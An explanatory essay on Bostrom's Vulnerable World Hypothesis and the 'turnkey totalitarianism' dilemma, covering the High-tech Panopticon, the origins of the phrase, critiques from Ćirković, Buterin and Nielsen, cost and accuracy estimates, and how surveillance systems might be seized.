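# Turnkey totalitarianism: the surveillance dilemma in Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis

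## What Bostrom argued and what "turnkey totalitarianism" means

The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (VWH) is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first becomes much better at policing individuals and settling problems between states. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, named the idea and worked out what would follow if it were true in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in *Global Policy* in November 2019. He argued that some technologies might let a few people kill on an enormous scale, that only very close surveillance of everybody could reliably stop them, and that governments might need the surveillance system before they knew what the danger was.

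He also granted that such a system would be dangerous in itself, and used the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism". A contractor hands over a turnkey project complete, so the buyer only has to turn the key. Turnkey totalitarianism is a surveillance and enforcement system that its builders meant for limited ends, but that whoever controls it could quickly use for total political control.

### The urn and the easy bomb

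Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. He adds that we can't put a ball back, because we "cannot un-invent" a technology.

Bostrom's main illustration, which he calls "easy nukes", imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. In reality, the physicist Leo Szilard read in September 1933 that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very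 hard to make.

Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the US government had banned nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, some of the physicists it put out of work would have guessed the reason. Employees would have leaked the secret, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method independently. If the authorities had tried to seize all glass and batteries, plenty of both would have remained in cupboards and rubble. Even in Bostrom's optimistic scenario, people give up electricity, and the authorities impose harsh surveillance and policing after many cities have been destroyed, with paid informants, constant police raids and on-the-spot executions. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

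### The exact claim

The formal statement of the VWH is narrower than the urn metaphor suggests. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He uses this term for the present world order, which he describes as having three features.

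States have a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop illegal acts before they happen. No state can make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to commit such an act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The world also has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. People and states also have a wide, recognizably human range of motives. Many want money, power, status or comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

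Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the population is well over a billion people, and more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by perhaps 15 per cent at most in the Great Depression. The threshold is therefore very high, though still far below extinction. Bostrom chose it to mark the point where the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thought that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

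The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because the world could leave the default condition in time. Bostrom regards whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Why surveillance matters chiefly for one kind of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that individuals or small groups would probably devastate civilization with it. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. A bomb of a few kilotons that took five semi-skilled people a year to build might not qualify, because most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, the technology would qualify, and Bostrom thinks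 civilization would probably last only a few years.

If each of *N* people who could use the technology has an independent chance *p* of choosing to, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. When *p* is one in a million, the chance that everyone refrains is 37 per cent with a million capable people and less than 1 per cent with five million. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable residual, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

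This is also why he puts little hope in shrinking the residual by persuasion. He estimates that halving it would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future black ball would need one willing user or thousands to devastate civilization, so he spreads his uncertainty evenly across several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual shrinks it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which cuts the risk by a tenth if the uncertainty spans three orders and by a twentieth if it spans six. The exact figures depend on the assumed spread, but the reduction would remain small under a fairly wide range of assumptions.

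Bostrom covers the other remedies more briefly. He argues that a general halt to technological development would be neither feasible nor desirable. Censorship delays the danger only until somebody rediscovers the secret. Controls on materials fail when the ingredients are widely available, and deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught. The remaining option is interception, which requires the police to see the preparations.

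His other types of vulnerability have less to do with watching individuals:

- In Type-2a ("safe first strike"), powerful states have strong incentives to use devastating weapons. Domestic surveillance does little about that and might make it worse, since effective states have fought the bloodiest wars.
- In Type-2b ("worse global warming"), a great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act. The authorities can usually punish polluters afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape.
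- In Type-0 ("surprising strangelets", after a hypothetical physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter), well-meaning people misjudge a hidden danger, so there is no plotter to catch.

Type-1 is the only case in which missing one person can be catastrophic. For the same reason, Bostrom holds that even one country without adequate controls would be unacceptable if the black ball were, for example, an easily made pandemic. He compares a state that refused to impose them, perhaps out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He therefore sees global governance in the Type-1 case as the means of making every government take part.

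### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficient surveillance might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time.

In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the system relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed day and night, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer may speak to the wearer over an audio link to ask for an explanation or a better view, and may send an inspector, a rapid response unit or a drone. If the wearer refuses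 to stop after repeated warnings, the police can make an arrest. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles.

The sketch includes some protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers. Bostrom says the details are only illustrative and offers variants in his notes. In one, a hundred random citizens see an anonymized clip, and it goes to the authorities if at least ten think it worth pursuing. In another, only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. He thought falling prices might soon make the full version affordable.

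The name "freedom tag" is satirical. In a note, Bostrom calls it an "Orwellian-sounding name" that he chose to remind readers of the full range of uses for such a system. He thus alludes to the danger of misuse some pages before he discusses it.

Bostrom imagines two political routes to the Panopticon. Societies might drift there through convenience, as consumer gadgets, advertising and ordinary crime control each add a little surveillance, until one more step completes it. Or a visible threat might frighten states into building it quickly. Without universal monitoring, frightened states might instead lock up anyone who, based on unreliable indicators, had more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. At that threshold, up to 99 innocent people would go to prison for each real plotter. Bostrom expects that the public would support roughly that ratio after a few great cities had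 been destroyed.

### The timing argument and the standby system

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build the Panopticon if they waited until a black ball was in sight. A reliable system would take many years to build, on top of the years needed to win political support, while the warning might be very short. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result in *Science* and a blogger, a few days later, explaining how anyone could use it for mass destruction. The lead time could then be hours or days. For international agreements, he thinks the lead time could even be negative if the threat leaves room for denial or if officials cannot explain it without spreading the recipe. He also points to the Cold War, when both sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

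If the system has to work within days, it has to exist beforehand. Bostrom suggests developing the capabilities for intrusive surveillance and real-time interception early, but not at first using them "to anything like their full extent". He does not specify how much of this standby system would run in quiet times, but the sensors, software, officers and legal powers would all have to be in place, because nobody could manufacture and hand out billions of tags in a weekend.

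The dilemma is that a society that waits to build the system may find it is too late, while one that builds it must rely on its present and future rulers to leave an instrument of total control mostly idle. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of building it. "Developing a system for turnkey totalitarianism means incurring a risk," he writes, "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned."

He has three replies:

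- Safeguards could lower the risk, above all "structured transparency", a design in which each party learns only what it legitimately needs and nobody can operate the system alone.
- A careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in a crisis, and so lower the risk of totalitarianism overall.
- Even if the risk of totalitarianism rose on balance, the added protection might be worth it.

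The last of these does not depend on the other two. Someone who thought the safeguards weak and the pre-emption story unlikely could still accept the system if the threat were probable and bad enough.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" was in use seven years before Bostrom's article, though people often credit him with it. In *Wired*'s April 2012 issue, the journalist James Bamford described a $2 billion data centre that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was building in Utah. One of his sources was William Binney, who according to Bamford in Democracy Now!'s *Exposed* had spent almost 40 years at the agency and had been in charge of automating its worldwide eavesdropping. Bamford said Binney had left because he thought the agency's conduct was unconstitutional. In a passage reproduced by the digital-rights group EFF (2012), Binney held his thumb and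 forefinger close together and said, "We are, like, that far from a turnkey totalitarian state." The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, denied the article's main claims before a House subcommittee. By December, Julian Assange of WikiLeaks was crediting Binney with the noun form, "turnkey totalitarianism", as SiliconANGLE (2012) reported.

Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who leaked details of the agency's programmes in June 2013, gave the idea its most famous wording. Barry Popik's *Turnkey Tyranny*, an entry on a website about the origins of phrases, quotes his statement and a post from 9 June that wrongly credits him with coining the expression. Snowden feared that only policy restrained the surveillance state, and that policy could change. A new leader would "flip the switch", citing "some new and unpredicted threat", and the public could do nothing about it. The result, he said,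 would be "turn-key tyranny". This is awkward for Bostrom's argument, because the standby system is meant for sudden emergencies, and Snowden expected a leader to use such an emergency as the excuse for switching it on.

Bostrom's own source was Julian Sanchez, whom he quotes just before the turnkey sentence. In a blog post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Sanchez had argued against two fellow libertarians who had defended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. He thought the test should be whether creating a surveillance system tipped the balance between state and citizen too far, even if nobody objected to its present use, rather than whether the benefit of each search outweighed its immediate harm. He imagined compulsory cameras in every home, which the state switches on only with a warrant and uses lawfully for years. Such an "architecture of surveillance",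 he wrote, would be hard to dismantle and too potent a tool if the wrong people ever got hold of it, and by the wrong people he meant the panicked and the self-righteous as well as the malicious.

The word "turnkey" does not occur in Sanchez's post, but a day after the post appeared, Salon's *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013) ran the same passage under that headline. The phrase was therefore linked to the argument six years before Bostrom's article. Bostrom cites Sanchez for the passage but gives no source for the phrase. Sanchez uses the cameras to argue against having such a system at all, while Bostrom uses them to describe a drawback that might be worth accepting. Campaigners still use the phrase for its original purpose. EFF's *Shut Down Turnkey Totalitarianism* (2026), an appeal for members, credits it to Binney.

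### Does Bostrom advocate building it?

In his 2019 article, Bostrom says that his reflections give a "pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason in favour that other reasons can outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is true, and he gives no figure for that probability. He also lists drawbacks, including despots who become safe from rebellion and people who grow bland and guarded because everything they say is on the record. He writes, "This paper offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments." He suggests starting with modest measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, tighter customer checks by biotech suppliers, and better tracking of key materials and equipment.

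Most of the press reported a different argument. Bostrom presented the idea at the TED conference in Vancouver on 17 April 2019, and Futurism reported that he considered mass government surveillance necessary. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, said he had suggested implementing the freedom tags, but also quoted his reply that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The transcript of the talk on the subtitling site Amara supports his reply. He asks the audience to imagine the necklace, jokes that calling it a freedom tag would "make it go down better", and later interrupts to stress the "huge downsides" and "massive risks".

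Critics have a better argument than the headlines do. They argue that how policymakers will read the work is what matters, and that its presentation invites them to read it as advice. Bostrom published the 2019 article in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications at the top. In the box, he writes that a general capacity to deal with black balls of the easy-nukes kind would require "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before the technology exists, and he omits his disclaimer about the overall balance. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a popular version published in the magazine *Aeon* in 2021, Bostrom and van der Merwe again offer no judgment on the balance. They then close by urging anyone able to influence preventive policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes there might be the only way to stabilize civilization.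 The 2019 article ends with nearly the same sentence. The word "turnkey" never comes up in Bostrom's TED talk, although some critics mistakenly say he made "turnkey totalitarianism" its centrepiece.

They have a stronger case when they object to how little space the dangers get. Bostrom discusses the benefits of surveillance over many pages and gives the dangers about a paragraph, plus the short passage on the standby system. He explains that the dangers are "already rather well known and widely appreciated". That may be reason enough in an article for philosophers, but it is a weak reason in one with a box for policymakers, because a minister who reads only Bostrom gets a detailed case for surveillance and only a reminder that there is a case against it. He also notes that, as far as the VWH is concerned, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose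 a scheme on everyone else, even by means that are not fully legitimate. He is describing what the hypothesis requires and does not endorse the outcome, but readers' alarm is understandable.

Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon, and anyone who cites him as having shown that it is justified has misread him. But he does hold that people should look more favourably on surveillance capacity once they take the VWH into account. He means specifically the power to suppress, with extreme reliability, acts that nearly everybody strongly opposes. Nothing in the sketch of the tag, the classifier and the officer, however, confines the machinery to acts of that kind.

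## Judging whether universal surveillance is needed and would work

Even if nobody ever abused it, a universal surveillance system would not be worth adopting if it missed too many plotters or if a narrower measure could stop the same attacks. Bostrom argues with some care that narrower measures would fail, but he says much less about how well surveillance would work. In his article, he calls for "extremely high reliability" without estimating how many plotters the High-tech Panopticon would miss or how many innocent people it would accuse.

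### Narrower measures

Halting technology in general would require nearly ending invention everywhere, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He does favour avoiding particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, which could let people enrich uranium with less energy and a smaller plant. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that risk. He calls the wider policy differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even a month's delay can matter if the danger lasts only until a defence is ready. But the policy gives no lasting protection where destruction permanently remains easier than defence.

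Restrictions on materials work when an attacker needs something scarce. Nuclear weapons are the best example. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that if people could efficiently turn electricity into explosive energy, a kilotonne would cost about $50,000, and that the American B83 bomb cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne. So energy is not what makes bombs hard to get. He also recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, refused to describe one way of making a crude plutonium bomb because he thought it was so simple. The obstacle is getting the plutonium, which states can guard, whereas they could not have guarded the glass and batteries needed for Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes".

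Changing people's motives would achieve little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of Type-1 risk. He thinks a new technology that lets an average person kill a million people is roughly as likely to let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. In a world of 8.2 billion, devastation means about 1.2 billion deaths, which would take some 1,200 attackers if each killed a million people, but only two if each killed a billion. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, halving it would reduce it from 8,200 people to 4,100, still more than enough to cause devastation in all five cases. His estimate is above zero because the real number of attackers might be close to the number needed. Deterrence does not work on people in the residual.

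Bostrom makes an exception for the first few years of a new technology, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Screening a few thousand people could then make a real difference. The United States already vets staff who handle dangerous pathogens, and it tightened access after the anthrax attacks of 2001. But he points out that a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules, and that the rules mostly cover samples of organisms, while the danger increasingly comes from information.

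His partial measures for biotechnology follow from this. They are a kind of surveillance, but of laboratories and suppliers rather than everyone. Besides the checks on staff and customers, he suggests licences for amateur biohacking, limits on access to some advanced instruments, and better protection for whistleblowers. A few closely monitored companies could synthesize DNA as a service, so that nobody needs to buy a synthesis machine. Funders could ask whether a line of work would lower the skill a bioterrorist needs.

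Bostrom rightly warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may not last. But an official judging a real proposal will usually have a particular danger in mind, and can ask whether everyone who wants to cause it must pass through some bottleneck of material, equipment or skill. If so, it makes sense to monitor the bottleneck. The case for monitoring everybody is strongest for dangers that have no bottleneck or that nobody can yet describe.

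### Mapping the dangers in advance

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks Bostrom gives up on steering technology too early. A good mechanic can find a fault among a car's tens of thousands of parts by using a mental map of which parts do what and which tend to fail. Ćirković wants a similar map of technology, showing which inventions lead to which others, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. Researchers could use it to find the black balls in Bostrom's urn and leave them there. He cites existing forecasting methods, such as patent analysis, expert surveys, and a technique aerospace researchers have used to rank options against conflicting criteria.

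Ćirković answers the objection that the space of possible technologies is too big to map by arguing that confident claims of impossibility have often been wrong. Auguste Comte, for example, wrongly said nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars. Ćirković concludes that the sceptic carries the burden of proof. This seems backwards if governments are going to rely on the map. The mechanic knows which parts fail because many cars have broken down, but nobody has that experience with civilizations.

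Nielsen uses a thought experiment to show how hard it is to map such dangers. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire is practically unknown there, and the inhabitants would find the idea implausible. But a little oxygen and an intense spark would set the sands alight, and the burning magnesium would break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. The inhabitants could map this danger only after learning a good deal of chemistry, and by then they would know how to start the fire. Nielsen adds that such recipes depend on accidents of history. Whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on what people's immune systems can already fight, so the map would go out of date.

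Bostrom would classify the proposal as risk assessment, which he says lowers risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure, and can raise risk by producing dangerous information. A good map of black balls would be very dangerous. If only a few people had it, it could still help them decide, for instance, which research to leave unfunded or which equipment to control, but it would be of little use once the instructions for making a black ball were public.

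### Whether surveillance makes more plotters

Ćirković's other proposal is to shrink the residual by opposing totalitarianism and deradicalizing the people it has damaged. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the residual, and he names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, she sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. If Ćirković is right, closer policing could bring creeping totalitarianism and radicalize more people, which would then seem to justify even closer policing.

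He supports this with scholarship on the nihilism of totalitarian movements, but he has no measurement of how many people surveillance radicalizes, and a novel can't provide one. Bostrom's logarithmic reasoning also weakens this argument. If halving the residual lowers the risk so little, doubling it should raise the risk by about as little. Suppose surveillance doubled the residual to 16,400 but caught 99% of plotters. Only 164 would get through, compared with 8,200 without surveillance. At that catch rate, radicalization would have to multiply the residual a hundredfold to cancel the benefit.

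It could do more damage than that in two situations. A standby system might frighten and embitter people for years without catching anyone, so that there are more plotters when the emergency comes. Some of the radicalized may also work inside the state, like Ye Wenjie, who does her harm from a military base that recruited her for her talent. Still, Ćirković presents both his ideas as additions to Bostrom's framework, and concedes in a note that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky enough world.

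### Defensive technology

For at least some threats, making the attack fail is a better alternative to surveillance. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, quotes the description of the freedom tag as an example of the centralized control he wants to avoid. The name d/acc stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means building technologies that favour defenders without giving more power to a central authority.

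He illustrates it with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Monitoring of wastewater and public social media has already stopped two earlier outbreaks. When a new virus appears, a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it within about a day of its sequencing, and instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Filters and ventilation have already cut transmission. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to shrink the outbreak. A disease that might have been five times worse than Covid is gone in two months, without anyone monitoring what individuals do at home.

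Bostrom would agree with much of this. His list of work to promote includes outbreak monitoring and better air filters. He also says that a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes good enough, so a pathogen that filters and masks can stop is not a black ball. His position is therefore hard to refute with examples of successful defence. The number of black balls also depends partly on what we do, which is a good reason to spend money on filters before tags.

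However, Buterin's scenario is fairly favorable to defenders, because it involves a single virus that people sequence early. An intelligent attacker might release several viruses in many cities and choose ones that spread for a long time before anyone falls ill. Cleaner air also wouldn't protect against a bomb, and Bostrom suspects there may be no technology that would.

Some enthusiasts for progress would go further than Buterin and speed up invention generally. They argue that every dangerous technology probably has an antidote, which faster research would find sooner. But an antidote protects nobody until people have made and distributed it, and defences have to be in place nearly everywhere because an attack may need to succeed only once, in one place. Nielsen adds that markets tend to supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it, and that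 neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved this problem. He suggests looking at taxes on harmful technologies and new ways to finance public goods.

The objection Buterin found most compelling is that society could not build all these defences in time if superintelligent AI were only a few years off. He prefers legal liability as a response, but if he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips could be designed to stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. This is also a standby system, but it controls a bottleneck, and he limits it to industrial hardware to avoid putting spy chips in ordinary laptops.

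### What $140 a year would buy

Bostrom writes that if the cost of the Panopticon fell to around $140 per person per year, everybody could be monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He offers this figure as a target and does not estimate how close the real cost is to it.

Bostrom's percentage is the right order of magnitude, but its accuracy depends on how one measures GDP. In 2019 there were about 7.7 billion people, so at $140 each the total cost would have been $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), or 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. With 8.2 billion people the cost is now $1.15 trillion, which is about 1 per cent of GDP at market rates (a little under $120 trillion) and less than 0.6 per cent at purchasing power parity. But prices have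 risen by about a quarter since 2019, and if the $140 rises with them, the market-rate share is again 1.2 per cent. Market rates are the better guide for cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices, and purchasing power parity is better for the wages of local officers.

The harder question is whether $140 a year, or 38 cents a day, is enough to pay for the tag, network, storage, AI analysis, officers and response units. At one megabit per second, a modest rate for several cameras, each tag would upload nearly four terabytes a year. AI analysis has become much cheaper since 2019, but the cost of human review depends on how often the software raises an alarm. If it flagged each person once a year and an officer spent ten minutes on each case, the world would need nearly half a million officers on duty every day, which is affordable. Weekly flags would raise that to 24 million.

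The average cost of $140 would also be a fifth of income in a country where income is $700 a head. Since a single uncovered country might be enough for disaster, rich countries would have to pay for poor ones. Bostrom expects the system to pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. That may be true of a system in full use, but a standby system would have most of the building costs and few of the savings, so governments would have a financial reason to use it against crimes such as burglary.

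### How accurate it would have to be

This illustration again uses Bostrom's figure of one person in a million, or 8,200 plotters. A system that caught 99.9 per cent of them would miss about eight. The table compares this with halving the residual, for the five weapons he treats as about equally likely. It assumes that each plotter still at large carries out one attack and that no two attacks kill the same people.

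| Deaths per attack | Attackers it takes to kill 15 per cent of humanity | 4,100 at large (residual halved) | 8 at large (99.9 per cent caught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,230 | Devastation | 8 million deaths |
| 10 million | 123 | Devastation | 80 million deaths |
| 100 million | 13 | Devastation | 800 million deaths |
| 1 billion | 2 | Devastation | Devastation |
| Everyone | 1 | Devastation | Devastation |

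So surveillance this good would do far more than a change in motives. It would keep the world below the threshold in three cases out of five, though that could still mean 800 million deaths. It would fail in the cases people fear most. If one attack is enough, a 99.9 per cent system has less than a one in 3,000 chance of missing nobody. To have a 99 per cent chance of missing nobody, a system could let through only about one plotter in 800,000.

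The system would also produce false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people in a year, it would flag 8.2 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each plotter. Bostrom thought a frightened public would accept about 100 per plotter, which would require a rate of 0.01 per cent. But his figure was for innocent people in prison, and a flag leads first to an officer who looks at the feed and may ask a question. Most people would accept far more than 100 such checks per plotter. The stricter ratio applies to whatever the officers do next. Bostrom also mentions a milder penalty, barring people under weak suspicion from the relevant equipment and materials.

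Even so, 0.01 per cent a year is very demanding for a machine that watches continuously. If the software made one judgement about each person every minute, it could raise only about one false alarm in five billion judgements. A high average score on ordinary video is weak evidence that a system can do this. To check a miss rate of one in 800,000, testers would need a very large number of recordings of people preparing the forbidden act, and no such recordings exist for a technology that nobody has invented. Real plotters would also know about the tag and try to work around it, although a tag that stops transmitting is easy to notice.

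The one-in-a-million figure is a guess. Bostrom notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so the residual is not empty. But a plotter needs the knowledge and the means as well as the motive, and some violent groups have demands that a government could negotiate over. If the residual is smaller, the system is more likely to succeed, but its burden on innocent people is harder to justify. At one in a hundred million, there would be 82 plotters, and a 99.9 per cent system would probably catch them all, but the same 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag 100,000 innocent people for each plotter.

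Bostrom says feasibility depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from harmless behaviour. He thinks a state making full use of existing technology could already deal with a considerable part of the Type-1 range. That is plausible for a plot that takes five people a year in a laboratory, but much less so for "easy nukes", where the preparations might consist of an afternoon with a window pane and a battery. The officers and software would also need instructions on what to look for, which in a sudden emergency would have to describe the dangerous act. If one officer in a million wanted to try it, a force of 24 million would include about two dozen such people.

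## Judging how likely the system is to be seized and the tyranny to last

The better a universal surveillance system worked, the more useful it would be to a tyrant. A system reliable enough to stop a lone plotter building a weapon from a window pane and a battery could also stop people planning a strike or a new political party. Anyone judging a proposal for such a system therefore has to estimate how likely somebody is to use it for political control, and how likely the resulting tyranny is to last. Duration matters because a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove is much worse than one that falls after twenty years, though both are disasters.

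### Four ways to turn the key

An elected government could change course without breaking any law. It would inherit the tags, the officers and the legal powers, and would only have to change what the software looks for. Bostrom also worries that ubiquitous surveillance could help an intolerant majority of voters impose its views on every part of life, because people with unpopular beliefs or unusual habits could no longer stay anonymous. People may also be slow to notice the change. The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, points out that Nazi Germany became totalitarian gradually, and that the state tried to control nearly every area of life only in the last years of the war.

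A coup would be faster. Bostrom mentions in a note that during the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. It still collapsed within days, after crowds gathered in Moscow and soldiers held back from attacking them. Nuclear weapons are not much help against a crowd in the capital, but a working Panopticon would have shown the plotters who was on the way to join the crowd and which officers were wavering.

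Emergency powers are a particular problem for such a system. People can demand the old rules back after a war or epidemic, but a black ball cannot be uninvented, so the danger never ends if no defence is possible. A government that switched the system on because of an easily made bomb could truthfully say thirty years later that the emergency was not over. The public might have no way to check, since a full explanation could reveal how to make the bomb. Bostrom notes that opponents of secrecy might argue that a government becomes dangerously unaccountable when it justifies draconian measures with secret information.

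There is better evidence that surveillance is slowly extended to lesser offences. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in six countries, using audits, procurement notices, journalism and other public sources. One was Sfera, a facial-recognition payment system that Moscow introduced to make paying on the metro easier. The same state later used it against protesters, without anyone having to seize it. By 2022, police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them before large public holidays, when they had not yet done anything.

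We can't estimate from six cases how often this happens. The researchers chose only systems with enough public documentation in English, and they left the features that prevent abuse for later work. Amsterdam built one of the six, SlimmeCheck, to detect welfare fraud. The city found in testing that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and dismantled it after a series of bias audits. The Israeli military has reportedly stopped using another, the targeting system Lavender. The other four are still expanding.

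Gradual extension of the surveillance system and a lawful change in policy both seem more likely to me than a coup, because they need no conspiracy and each step can look reasonable.

 The routes can also combine: a government might extend the system for years and then use an emergency to remove whatever limits were left.

### What ended past tyrannies

Bostrom warns of despots who no longer need to fear rebellion and of a graver danger, a captured world government. If a pernicious ideology or interest group took control of one, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live.

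The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long, but Caplan leans towards thinking that this was accidental rather than inherent to totalitarianism. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Communist rule was very secure while they were starving millions of people to death, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concedes that there are few cases, and that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc basically counts as one.

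In Caplan's account, the weak point of past totalitarian regimes was succession. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao could have had killed, in effect privatized Chinese farming. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and it appointed Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms snowballed. Caplan thinks new leaders moderated their policies mainly because freer countries existed alongside their own. Senior officials saw the outside world and lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it would stagnate until its neighbours were strong enough to overthrow it.

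A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate safely, and its future leaders would have no direct evidence that people could live better. In correspondence that Caplan reports, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was that it might become totalitarian once no free country was left outside it.

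He admitted he was guessing, but gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives reasons to think the danger is small. A regime would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. But a surveillance system against Type-1 threats has to cover every country, so its builders would already have done some of this. Separate national systems would preserve more of Caplan's safety valve than a single world system, but they would also make it easier for one government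 to opt out and let a plotter through.

### AI in place of informers and police

Caplan doubted that better surveillance by itself would make totalitarianism last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without a camera in every home. The people who threatened the regime were secret sceptics inside the party, and cameras would not expose them. He worried more about brain scans and genetic tests for political temperament, which might expose them, and about life extension, which could spare a dictator the problem of succession.

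AI makes his distinction less clear. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom said that governments could already collect huge amounts of communications but could do little with them beyond mapping who talked to whom and assigning an analyst to read one suspect's emails. AI could estimate every citizen's opinion of the leader, combine that estimate with data from facial recognition and card payments, and write a different persuasive message for each person. A sufficiently powerful regime might then make itself "immune to overthrow". If party officials had to wear tags too, the same analysis might pick out some of Caplan's sceptics. It would probably do worse with someone like Gorbachev, whose full intentions are still unclear and who may not have known in 1985 how far his reforms would go.

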